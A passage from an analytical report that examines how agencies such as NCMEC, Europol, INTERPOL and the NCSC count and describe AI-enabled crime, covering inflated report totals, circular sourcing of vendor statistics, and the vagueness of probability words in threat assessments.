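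The false matches distorted the overall total as well as the AI figure, making up about 5% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that the CyberTipline received in 2025. They also took up attention, though Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that nobody could act on Amazon's reports.

### What the remaining reports show

In March 2026 NCMEC published a breakdown of the year's reports that lets readers separate reports of crimes in which somebody used AI from others with "AI" in the label.

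| What the company reported | Reports in 2025 | Did an offender use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's matches in training data | 1.1 million | No |
| Other companies' finds in training data | 12,000+ | No |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ | Yes, though perhaps not the person in possession |
| Users uploading a file with a written prompt to generate abuse material | 30,000+ | Yes, at least in the attempt |
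| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no prompt in the report | 145,000+ | Apparently |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | Yes |
| AI connection unclear | 133,000+ | Unknown |

The four categories that describe an offender using AI add up to about 185,000 reports, an eighth of the 1.5 million. Even excluding Amazon's reports, 40% of the rest do not contain enough information to tell what part AI played.

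Much depends on the 145,000 reports, which NCMEC describes in three different ways. Its page about generative AI says users were trying "to engage or alter" an abuse file with the technology. *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which presents the breakdown, says they used it to "alter or manipulate" such files. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material, which matches the breakdown only if it includes all 145,000. Somebody who uploads an abuse image to a chatbot and asks for a description has "engaged" with it, and has very likely committed a crime, but has not tried to generate anything. Without the prompts, NCMEC may be unable to tell whether a user tried to generate material or only asked about a file.

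This uncertainty also affects Pfefferkorn's argument, made in January, that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material. She relied partly on McNulty, who had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The breakdown two months later showed about 330,000 such reports, which is hard to reconcile with that remark. If most of the 145,000 were attempts to alter images, Pfefferkorn's conclusion was too reassuring. If they were mostly uploads, she may still be right about newly generated material, since only 7,000 reports clearly describe users who had made or possessed it.

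AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon rose from between 36,000 and 67,000 in 2024 to about 330,000 in 2025, a five- to ninefold increase. The 2024 figure depends on how many of Amazon's reports that year carried the AI label. At least some of the increase probably came from more offending.

But companies were also changing how they searched and what they reported. A data scientist at Thorn, a charity that makes detection software, told Bloomberg about a "big shift" in the past year towards companies asking for help cleaning their training data. AI services may also have gained users, which would increase reports even if the same proportion of people misused them. OpenAI may account for most of the reports that didn't come from Amazon. Pfefferkorn cites 75,000 reports from OpenAI in the first half of 2025, when all companies other than Amazon filed about 105,000 AI-related reports.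 A new detection tool at OpenAI could therefore have substantially changed the non-Amazon total.

NCMEC handles this problem well for child sex trafficking. Companies' reports of that crime rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory. But it writes that reports involving AI underscore the technology's "increasing role" in the abuse of children, and does not estimate how much of the increase in those reports came from better detection.

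The 2026 figures could mislead people in the opposite direction. Amazon's *CSAM Transparency Report 2025* describes improvements to its scanning that substantially reduce false positives. Suppose Amazon files 4,000 reports from training data in 2026 while AI-related reports from everyone else double to 660,000. NCMEC's total would still fall by more than half, from 1.5 million to 664,000. Other companies have changed their practices too. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, NCMEC writes that the companies under inquiry have significantly improved their reporting. This helps investigators but makes 2026 harder to compare with 2025.

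### Looking at each item

Britain's Internet Watch Foundation counts an item only after an analyst has assessed it, which is slower but avoids the worst of these errors. That rule would have kept Amazon's false matches out of the total, but NCMEC could not have applied it to them because it never received the pictures.

NCMEC's staff do examine many of the files that other companies send. Between January 2023 and December 2025 they categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the files had marked only about 11,000 that way, even though the form had offered the option since October 2023. So companies in general were failing to flag most of the AI-generated files they submitted, while one company's reports greatly inflated the number of AI-related reports.

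The 158,000 figure is the best NCMEC has for AI-generated material, because people reviewed the files and the unit is clear. It can't show a trend, because NCMEC publishes a single total for three years. It also doesn't show the number of victims, since one offender can generate hundreds of images of the same child. NCMEC separately counts more than 275 identified victims, a figure that is certainly incomplete but refers to actual children.

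Counting item by item also has weaknesses. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts search for material themselves, so their total can rise because they searched more. The method also depends on analysts being able to tell generated images from photographs. As image generators improve, analysts may mistake more generated images for photographs, so the count of AI-generated images could fall even while offenders make more of them.

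## Are the sources behind a claim independent of one another?

A minister who doubts one agency's figure will probably look for other bodies that agree with it, but their agreement supports the figure only if they reached it separately. In circular reporting, one original claim looks like several because different bodies repeat it. For example, a security company publishes an estimate, a police agency puts it in an assessment, a newspaper attributes it to the police, and the company cites the newspaper in its next report.

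Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much repetition can mislead. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that fraudsters in a certain city have started cloning voices. Each of her informants would report it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One report is three times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Three informants who each found out separately multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, to 27 to 9, or 75%. If two of them were only repeating what the first had said, the chance would still be 25%.

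If the second and third informants had only repeated the first, they would have told the analyst the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so their reports would leave the probability at 25%. If she mistook them for independent reports, she would be three times as confident as she should be.

A second agency adds evidence if it checks a claim before repeating it. For example, a second agency might compare the first informant's claim with its own files, and pass it on 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Its endorsement would then double the odds that the claim is true to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the agency would have rejected a false claim. Sources can also share an error without copying each other. Three banks that all rely on customers' guesses about AI will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

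### Vendor claims in police reports

Police agencies often disclose in a footnote that a claim came from somebody else. Europol writes that the dark web "remains an important hub for malicious large language models", meaning chatbots built or altered to work without safety rules. The passage cites only a November 2025 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Europol works mainly from investigations, so it may have seen such models in its own cases, but it mentions none in the passage. If it had not seen any, the Europol passage and the Unit 42 article count as one source for the claim.

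In its fraud chapter, Europol reports that criminals frequently rely on jailbroken public chatbots. It attributes this to "industry intelligence" without a reference, so a reader cannot tell whether the source is again Unit 42.

Of the 45 notes in Europol's reference list, 21 cite its own publications. Many of these are announcements of police operations that Europol supported, for which it is a natural source. But it also cites its own earlier assessment, from 2025, for the claim that cybercriminal networks are particularly active in fraud against payment systems, and that assessment is not independent support.

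INTERPOL (2026) sets stricter rules for its African report, which it says covers only trends observed between January and December 2025 and avoids speculation and unverified claims. Yet in the chapter on AI, INTERPOL reports that deepfake incidents in Africa rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The figure comes from Smile ID, a company that checks people's identities for other businesses. Smile ID is not among the five private partners whose data INTERPOL used to check its survey.

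Smile ID, an identity-checking company, presumably counts fakes that people submit when they try to open an account with one of its customers. But INTERPOL illustrates the rise with deepfakes of officials, executives and family members, most of which would reach victims by phone or social media without passing through an identity check. INTERPOL gives no underlying numbers, so the rise could have been from 10 incidents to 70 or from 10,000 to 70,000. Smile ID may also have gained customers or improved its detector in those six months. Even a perfectly measured rise in 2024 could not support INTERPOL's statement in the same chapter that AI became "the core operational driver" of African cybercrime in 2025.

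INTERPOL cites Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for the rise in reported losses from $192 million to $484 million. It dates that reference December 2025, so Microsoft is unlikely to have had figures for the full year. Victims usually report losses to the police, and Microsoft may have taken its totals from police data. If so, INTERPOL is citing police figures that only appear to be independent evidence.

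One case described elsewhere in INTERPOL's report might explain the rise. In 2025 an INTERPOL operation broke up a network in Zambia that had taken $300 million from 60,000 victims. INTERPOL reports an increase of $292 million and 52,000 victims for the whole continent. If the 2025 totals include the Zambian network, it accounts for more than the entire increase. INTERPOL does not mention this network in its explanation for the rise, which starts with AI-facilitated scams.

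### A laboratory program on two pages

INTERPOL describes a program called PromptLock twice, citing the same web page by the security company ESET both times. In the chapter on AI, INTERPOL calls it an "emerging strain" of ransomware that uses generative AI to write, adapt and run its own malicious code. Three pages later, INTERPOL calls it the first known strain to write ransom notes with AI, but adds that it "remains a concept created in academia".

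The second passage makes clear that PromptLock is a demonstration, and INTERPOL expects criminals to use something similar in future. A police chief who read only the first passage would probably count AI-written ransomware among the threats the country already faces. If the chief then found ESET's page while looking for confirmation, it would seem to agree with the passage, although both concern the same academic program.

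A working demonstration shows that somebody can build such a program, which is a reason to expect criminals to try, but it cannot show that any of them used one to attack anyone in Africa in 2025.

### Eighty per cent of ten gangs

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors work with MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the other two work for the cybersecurity company Safe Security.

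The paper attributes 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks it recorded, or 80.83%, to eight gangs that it labels "AI-enabled". It applies the label to whole gangs, so every attack by a labelled gang counts as AI-enabled. If one LockBit member had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would have counted.

The total of 2,811 also covers much less than the phrase "recorded ransomware events" suggests. A later table gives yearly counts for ten gangs, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811, so the total appears to include only those ten gangs' attacks in that year. Subtracting the attacks by two of them, Play (340) and Medusa (199), leaves the 2,272. Because the total omits all other gangs, the share would still have been 80.83% if they had carried out another 3,000 attacks without AI. But the table's heading describes all ten gangs as "AI associated",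 which would make the share 100%.

The evidence for the labels was thin. Siegel and colleagues cite advisories from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, for four of the gangs, which were responsible for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks. According to Gooding's *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (2025), none of those advisories mentions AI. The RansomHub advisory, *#StopRansomware* (2024), published by CISA, the FBI and two other organisations, has a table of the gang's tools that includes Mimikatz, which extracts passwords, and WinSCP, which copies files, but no AI tool. The advisory also dates RansomHub to February 2024, whereas Siegel and colleagues count 117 of its attacks in 2023. They may have included attacks under its earlier names, Cyclops and Knight.

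For the Akira gang, the paper cites a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. A prediction about 2025 cannot show that Akira used AI in its 314 attacks in 2024. For FunkSec, the paper cites an article by the security company Check Point. FunkSec allegedly did use AI, but it accounts for only 74 of the attacks. The paper also lists 29 hacking groups said to use AI, citing a Microsoft article and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, without matching the evidence to each group. Elsewhere it gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered" attacks, though both date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

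In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the trade site SecureWorld, that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". By then the figure had appeared under the names of a university, a security company and a trade publication, with government advisories in the footnotes, but every appearance of it came from the same count of ten gangs.

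Security researchers sharply criticized the paper at the end of October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense and that Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods. MIT then removed the paper from its website and said it was working on a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The criticism was deserved, but it doesn't show that ransomware gangs seldom use AI, and their use of it is still unmeasured.

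### Eight million deepfakes

In *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, the UK government estimates that people shared 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributes the numbers to "government figures", which suggests that officials had counted the deepfakes.

The 8 million figure is older than that. In February 2025, Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* quoted a government case study in which the same 8 million was "projected" for the year ahead. In a newer case study, the UK government writes that around eight million deepfakes "were shared". The number stayed the same while its description changed from a projection to an estimate and then to a fact. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an actual count of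 deepfakes during 2025 had matched the projection.

The projection probably comes from simple arithmetic. Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024-2025* notes that 8 million is consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months. Four doublings in two years would turn 500,000 into 8 million. Proofly credits the 500,000 to DeepMedia, a company that makes deepfake detectors, and Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* credits it to "DeepMedia via Reuters". Both accounts are second-hand, so DeepMedia is the likely but unconfirmed origin, and neither explains how DeepMedia arrived at the number.

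Both describe the 500,000 as video and voice deepfakes shared on social media worldwide. That figure is a poor measure of crime in Britain because it would include harmless parodies and clips that nobody in Britain saw. It would also leave out still images, such as fake nude pictures, although the government's definition of a deepfake includes images.

In Fortune (2025), a deepfake researcher credited the same two numbers to the security firm DeepStrike. But DeepStrike's *Deepfake Statistics 2025* states that earlier versions of the page only repeated the British government's estimate. A British official looking for outside confirmation could have traced the numbers from Fortune to DeepStrike and back to the government's own estimate.

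The Fortune article also gives annual growth of nearly 900%, which would mean a tenfold increase each year and about 50 million deepfakes by 2025. DeepStrike points out that the two figures imply roughly fourfold growth a year.

DeepStrike writes that no authoritative system counts every deepfake. It cites one study, based on media reports, that verified 821 attacks involving 3.46 million files in the first half of 2026, or more than 4,000 files per attack. At the same ratio, 8 million deepfakes would come from about 1,900 attacks, so a minister needs to know whether a figure counts files or attacks.

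Sometimes an agency names its source but the press leaves it out. INTERPOL credited an estimate of $442 billion in worldwide losses from all fraud, with or without AI, to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. In its March 2026 fraud assessment, quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, the agency called this "one estimate" and warned that many victims never report fraud. The headline of Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025* credits INTERPOL. A reader who saw both INTERPOL's figure and the Alliance's could mistake them for independent estimates that agree, when they are the same estimate.

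### What a cross-check has to show

Police agencies have good reason to use vendors' data, because they often have little of their own. In INTERPOL's African survey, 89% of respondents described underreporting of ransomware as a pervasive problem. INTERPOL names only five countries that require disclosure within three days: Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa. Without vendors' detections, police would know very little about ransomware elsewhere on the continent.

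INTERPOL used its partners' data to "validate trends and eliminate reporting bias", and checked press and other public reports against police cases. Such checks can turn a company's claim into usable evidence, but the partners' data are biased too. For example, the security company TrendAI detected ransomware 16,997 times in Cabo Verde and 5,822 times in Nigeria, which has several hundred times as many people. The difference is more likely due to where TrendAI has customers, or to a single badly infected network, than to a surge in gangs targeting Cabo Verde.

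Two sources can also agree because they share a bias. TrendAI made 92% of its African ransomware detections in South Africa. If South African companies bought more security software than those elsewhere in Africa, and South African police had better forensic laboratories, both TrendAI and the police would find more ransomware there, even if gangs attacked every country equally. The police figures would then seem to confirm TrendAI's, although both were biased.

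A check on a claim is useful only if it draws on evidence with a separate origin. British police already apply this rule to informants' stories. Under the same rule, a case that police opened on a vendor's tip could not confirm the vendor's report about that case.

The evidence also has to concern the same claim. After citing the sevenfold rise, INTERPOL describes a deepfake video in Uganda that promoted a fraudulent investment and cost victims more than $2 million. This example supports the claim that fraudsters have used deepfakes in Uganda, but it doesn't show how fast their use grew at identity checks. To test that, police could draw 500 account-opening frauds at random from each of the two quarters. If deepfakes appeared in 5 of the first 500 (1%), a sevenfold rise in their share would mean about 35 in the second. If police found only 8 in the second, the rise probably happened only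 among Smile ID's customers, or only in what its detector flagged.

Finally, the check must be able to show that a claim is wrong. An analyst who searches thousands of files for one case resembling a vendor's claim will usually find it, whether or not the claim is true in general. In the voice-cloning example, a match like that would leave the odds almost unchanged. INTERPOL would need to publish how many cases it compared, how many contradicted the vendors, and what it did with the claims that failed. Its procedure did not stop it from listing PromptLock as an emerging strain.

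Agencies can at least mark which evidence is their own. In their advisory on RansomHub, the FBI, CISA, MS-ISAC and HHS attribute their tables of suspicious files and internet addresses to FBI investigations, and say the advisory as a whole also draws on reports by others. They also warn that some of the addresses date back to 2020 and need checking before anyone blocks them. Europol could similarly mark whether each of its claims about malicious chatbots comes from its own cases or from a company's report, without revealing anything about an investigation.

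## Do probability words tell readers how sure the analysts are?

An agency can have good, independent evidence for a claim and still mislead readers with its wording. When Europol writes that attacks meant to knock websites offline "will likely continue", one minister may take this to mean a 60% chance and another a 90% chance. Analysts call words like "likely" estimative language because they express how probable the writer thinks something is.

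### From a "serious possibility" to official scales

Analysts can agree on a probability word and still mean different odds by it. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who tried to define these words, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964). In a March 1951 estimate, he and his colleagues called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

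Kent proposed a table of five phrases, ranging from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) through "probable" (75%, give or take 12) to "almost certainly not" (7%). He had first tried 11 phrases, but they drew finer distinctions than the intelligence could support. He kept "possible" for events to which analysts could not assign odds, and banned adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up on printing the table in every estimate. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found that readers broadly agreed on "probable" but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

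British and American agencies eventually adopted Kent's idea, and now use probability yardsticks, published tables that tie each estimative word to a range of percentages. The British one comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets standards for government analysts. The American one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (*ICD 203*), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the office first set these standards in 2007 and last approved them in June 2023. The American ranges below are from the directive, as given in Mandel and Irwin's *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021).

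| British yardstick | Range | American directive | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

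The scales mostly agree, but a 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The British ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts a chance at 22% has to round it before choosing a word. Kent wanted to ban phrases like "realistic possibility". The British scale now gives the phrase a fixed meaning, but readers who haven't seen the table won't know what it is.

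### How probable, and on how much evidence

Readers can't tell from a probability how much evidence supports it. Kent gives the example of an officer describing aerial photographs of a new airfield. The officer calls it "almost certainly" military, because all the aircraft on it are military and many stand in protected bays. He then says the country will "probably" lengthen the runways. He has almost no evidence for this beyond the shape of the ground, and the country's leaders may not have decided yet.

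Analytic confidence is the strength of the evidence behind a judgement, as distinct from the probability of the event being judged. Suppose two analysts in different cities want to know whether more than a tenth of scam calls use cloned voices. One tests 1,000 randomly chosen recordings and finds 103 clones. The other tests 10 and finds one. If neither had any view beforehand, the first should put the probability at roughly 65% and the second at roughly 70%, so both would write "likely". Each then tests another 10 calls and finds no clones. The first analyst's figure falls to about 60%, and the second's falls to 36%.

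A minister who reads only "likely" can't tell these judgements apart. Running another hundred tests before hiring a fraud squad would be sensible in the second city but would probably change little in the first.

The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. They are different measures, since an analyst can have medium confidence that the chance of something is 10%. Experts also confuse them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has a separate scale for each. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* says that having two scales may cause confusion, and treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not".

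The NCSC gives no confidence levels in either of its assessments of AI and cyber attacks. Its "almost certainly" could rest on hundreds of classified reports or on a good argument about cheap software. (Anthropic does the reverse in its misuse reports, attaching "high" or "medium" confidence to some attributions without giving a probability.)

### One day, several probabilities

The main judgement in the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (24 January 2024) was that AI would "almost certainly" increase both the volume and the impact of cyber attacks within two years. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a chance of at least 95%.

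The analysts were more careful about ransomware. They reasoned that AI helps with phishing, which often gives ransomware gangs their way in, so AI would "likely" add to the threat, meaning a 55–75% chance. In its press release that day, the NCSC dropped the "likely" and wrote that AI "will contribute" to ransomware. It also listed ransomware among the attacks that AI would "almost certainly" increase, and quoted a director of the National Crime Agency who called an increase in the threat "likely". A journalist could have put the chance at 65%, 95% or 100%, depending on which of that day's statements they used.

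By May 2025, the NCSC was using "almost certainly" in five of its six key judgements. One is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. It's hard to imagine how that could turn out false, so readers learn little from the 95% probability that "almost certainly" stands for.

The main forecast became harder to interpret. The analysts wrote that AI will almost certainly help attackers carry out parts of an intrusion better and with less effort, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity" of threats. It is unclear whether "almost certainly" also applies to the increase. A few paragraphs later, they call a rise in the volume and impact of intrusions "highly likely", or 80–90%. If that is their actual estimate, they were slightly less sure than in 2024, when they put a similar rise at 95% or more, though they don't mention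 changing their minds.

The analysts also appear to have become less sure about the present. In 2024 they stated as fact that all types of attacker were "already using AI, to varying degrees", but in 2025 they wrote that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI". The later sentence covers more specific uses, including research into software flaws, which may justify the change, but a reader comparing the two documents would have to work that out alone.

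Europol's 2026 assessment has no probability yardstick or confidence ratings, although an appendix describes its indicators and sources. This makes its statements about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, hard to interpret. In the fraud chapter, Europol calls such systems "a developing driver for crime" and predicts that criminals' adoption of them will raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels". In the final chapter, it writes that cybercriminals "have already begun leveraging" agentic systems that can carry out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement.

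These passages can be reconciled. A few gangs might be trying out such systems while most fraudsters have never used one, and a system capable of running a whole fraud may be used only to send the first message. But Europol presents the final chapter as examples of what future cybercrime might look like, so the sentence could describe cases in its files or be a forecast in the wrong tense. Using a yardstick would not by itself have settled which, but it would have pushed the drafters to write something like "it is highly likely that at least one group ran a fraud from first contact to payment without human help in 2025".

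Europol's sentence also seems to conflict with a British judgement. In May 2025 the NCSC said fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" to be developed in the period to 2027, meaning a 25–35% chance. The two agencies may be discussing different things, since the NCSC meant advanced attacks and Europol's criminal workflow could be a simple scam. The British judgement will also be hard to settle. In most of Anthropic's hacking cases from September 2026, AI ran the attack but people chose the targets, so whether the attacks were "fully automated" depends on whether choosing a target counts as part of the attack.

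### Trying to score "almost certainly"

The two years covered by the 2024 judgement ended in January 2026, but nobody can check whether it came true because the NCSC didn't specify what it would count. "Volume" could mean phishing emails, attempted break-ins or successful ones, and better email filters could reduce the successes even as attempts rose sharply. "Impact" could mean money lost, data stolen or days offline. The NCSC also didn't give a figure for 2023 to compare later years with.

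The causal claim has a worse problem, because neither a rise nor a fall in attacks would refute it. The analysts wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers have harnessed AI effectively. By that rule, any increase confirms the forecast, even if it happened because gangs recruited more people or companies put more systems online. If attacks decreased, the analysts could still say that the number would have fallen further without criminal use of AI, because they expected AI to strengthen defences too. Van Duyne and Vander Beken made much the same complaint about Europol's first assessments.

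The forecast also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" before 2026, so anyone who thinks AI improved enough in those two years to count as a breakthrough could declare the forecast void.

Some evidence comes close to a test. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and describes attacks as "steadily increasing", but gives no count of attacks and no figure for 2024. The number of brands is also a poor measure of the number of attacks, because gangs often rename themselves. The FBI's AI label doesn't help either, because ransomware victims can seldom tell whether a gang used AI, and the FBI only began using the label in 2025.

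Other evidence weighs against the NCSC's forecast. The National Crime Agency judged that cybercriminals' overall capabilities did not increase in 2025. Hughes and colleagues, whose forum data end six weeks before the forecast period does, found little change in hacking. Neither result refutes the forecast, since the forum data leave out states and organised gangs, and the number of attacks can grow without attackers becoming more capable. The forecast may well have been right, given how cheaply a chatbot writes phishing emails, but the evidence supports much less than 95% confidence.

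The NCSC's 2024 assessment does provide a basis for a better test. One table rates how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack. For organised crime groups, it lists "uplift" for phishing and other deception, but only "minimal uplift" for malicious software and tools that exploit flaws. If AI was driving attacks, break-ins that start with a deceptive message should therefore have grown faster than break-ins through software flaws. Suppose incident-response firms, which investigate attacks for clients, handled 400 deceptive-message cases in 2023 and 600 in 2025, while software-flaw cases rose from 300 to 330. Growth of 50% against 10% would be decent evidence that AI had helped, but not proof, because one unusual year can distort the comparison. For example, Cl0p's mass attack through the MOVEit flaw could have inflated the 2023 figure for software flaws.

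The 2024 judgement could then have read: "There is a 95% chance that ten named incident-response firms will handle at least 20% more break-ins through deceptive messages in 2025 than in 2023, and that this growth will exceed the growth in break-ins through software flaws by at least ten percentage points." The claim about impact would need its own forecast, perhaps of the median number of days a victim spends offline. The NCSC's analysts might well have refused to assign a 95% chance to the rewritten sentence. If so, much of their near-certainty came from the vagueness of the original.

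A forecast like this can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If both parts came true, a 95% forecast would score (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. If either part failed, it would score (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

One score is weak evidence about an analyst, since a 95% forecast should fail one time in twenty. If one of 20 such forecasts fails, the average score is 0.0475. If five fail, it is 0.2275, and saying 75% each time would have given a better average of 0.1875. The score therefore penalises analysts who write "almost certainly" when they only mean "likely".

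### What readers think the words mean

Publishing a yardstick doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues ran the largest test, which *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes as covering 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the science news site SciDev.Net, say it had more than 10,000 participants. Participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the scientists had meant. On average, their estimates were closer to 50% than the scientists intended.

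*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports on an experiment in which some participants could click on a link to the IPCC's scale, while others saw the range in brackets after each word. On average, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with the brackets. Participants followed the link only about one time in eight. In a separate study by Budescu's group, people's best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with no scale and 19% with a table, so the table did not help. Brackets raised the figure to 30%.

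The IPCC's scale is unusually confusing because "likely" covers anything above 66%, including everything that is "very likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore tested the American intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They randomly assigned 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, to four groups. All four groups read the same eight sentences from American intelligence reports, on subjects such as the security of Afghanistan.

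| How readers could see the percentages | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimate inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to the full table | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people who had the link clicked on it. Those who did still matched the official ranges only 44% of the time on average, perhaps because they typically looked up just two of the eight sentences.

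The overlap measure was somewhat harsh because it marked readers down for giving a range narrower than the official one. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin rescored the answers without this penalty. The averages rose to 51% with no scale, 60% with the link and 82% with brackets, so brackets still scored highest.

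The order of the word and the number may also matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which the European Food Safety Authority uses, describes an experiment in which people read either "unlikely (20% chance)" or "20% chance (unlikely)". People tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what could happen when the word came first, but their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one when the number came first.

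These results should also apply to crime assessments, because crime analysts use the same words. Europol gives its readers no probability ranges to look up. The NCSC prints its yardstick near the top of each assessment, which is better than linking to it, but a reader who reaches "highly likely" four pages later still has to remember the range or scroll back.

None of these experiments tested ministers or police chiefs, who may be more practised readers than the public, but practice doesn't stop people from reading their own opinions into vague words. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses a study in which people estimated the probabilities implied by American intelligence reports. Their estimates correlated strongly with their personal forecasts of the same events. Wintle and colleagues add that the severity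 of a harm affects how people interpret such words. A "likely" increase in child abuse images may therefore suggest a different probability from a "likely" increase in spam.

### Whether the forecasts come true

Readers who know what analysts mean by "likely" also need to know how often the events that analysts call "likely" happen. The best evidence comes from Canada, where Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts attached a number to each forecast in internal drafts, such as 1 out of 10 for the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. The versions that policymakers received expressed these probabilities only in words.

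The forecasts were very good. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Giving the events' overall frequency as the probability every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts erred mostly by being too cautious, since events they rated at 9 out of 10 happened almost every time. Changing every 7.5 to a 9 and every 9 to a 10 would have improved their calibration.

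Barnes had promoted the use of numbers in that unit, so he had an interest in a good result. But two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, later examined 3,622 forecasts and translated the wording of 2,013 of them into numbers. Those were also accurate but too cautious.

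This success applies much less to crime assessments than the findings about readers do. Forecasts about crime are harder to check than forecasts about whether a war will start, because no one knows, for example, how many scam calls used a cloned voice last year. Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. They also left out forecasts that depended on a condition. The NCSC's main judgement of 2024 would have been excluded for both reasons. Another 16% of the unconditional forecasts never received a number, because words like "could" and "might" were too vague to translate.

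Crime analysts may also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes, because a prediction that AI will "increase the threat" may never be proved right or wrong, whereas an election forecast can be checked within months. The existence of official standards is also not evidence that they improve accuracy. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that many accepted practices in intelligence analysis became standard because respected insiders favoured them, before anyone had tested whether they worked.

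Nobody has published a comparable score for the NCSC, the National Crime Agency or Europol, so we don't know whether their analysts are too cautious, too bold or neither. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies against making their forecasts more extreme until they have studied their own record. For the same reason, the Canadian analysts' underconfidence doesn't justify reading a British "likely" as "highly likely".

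## Does a lack of evidence mean a lack of AI-enabled crime?

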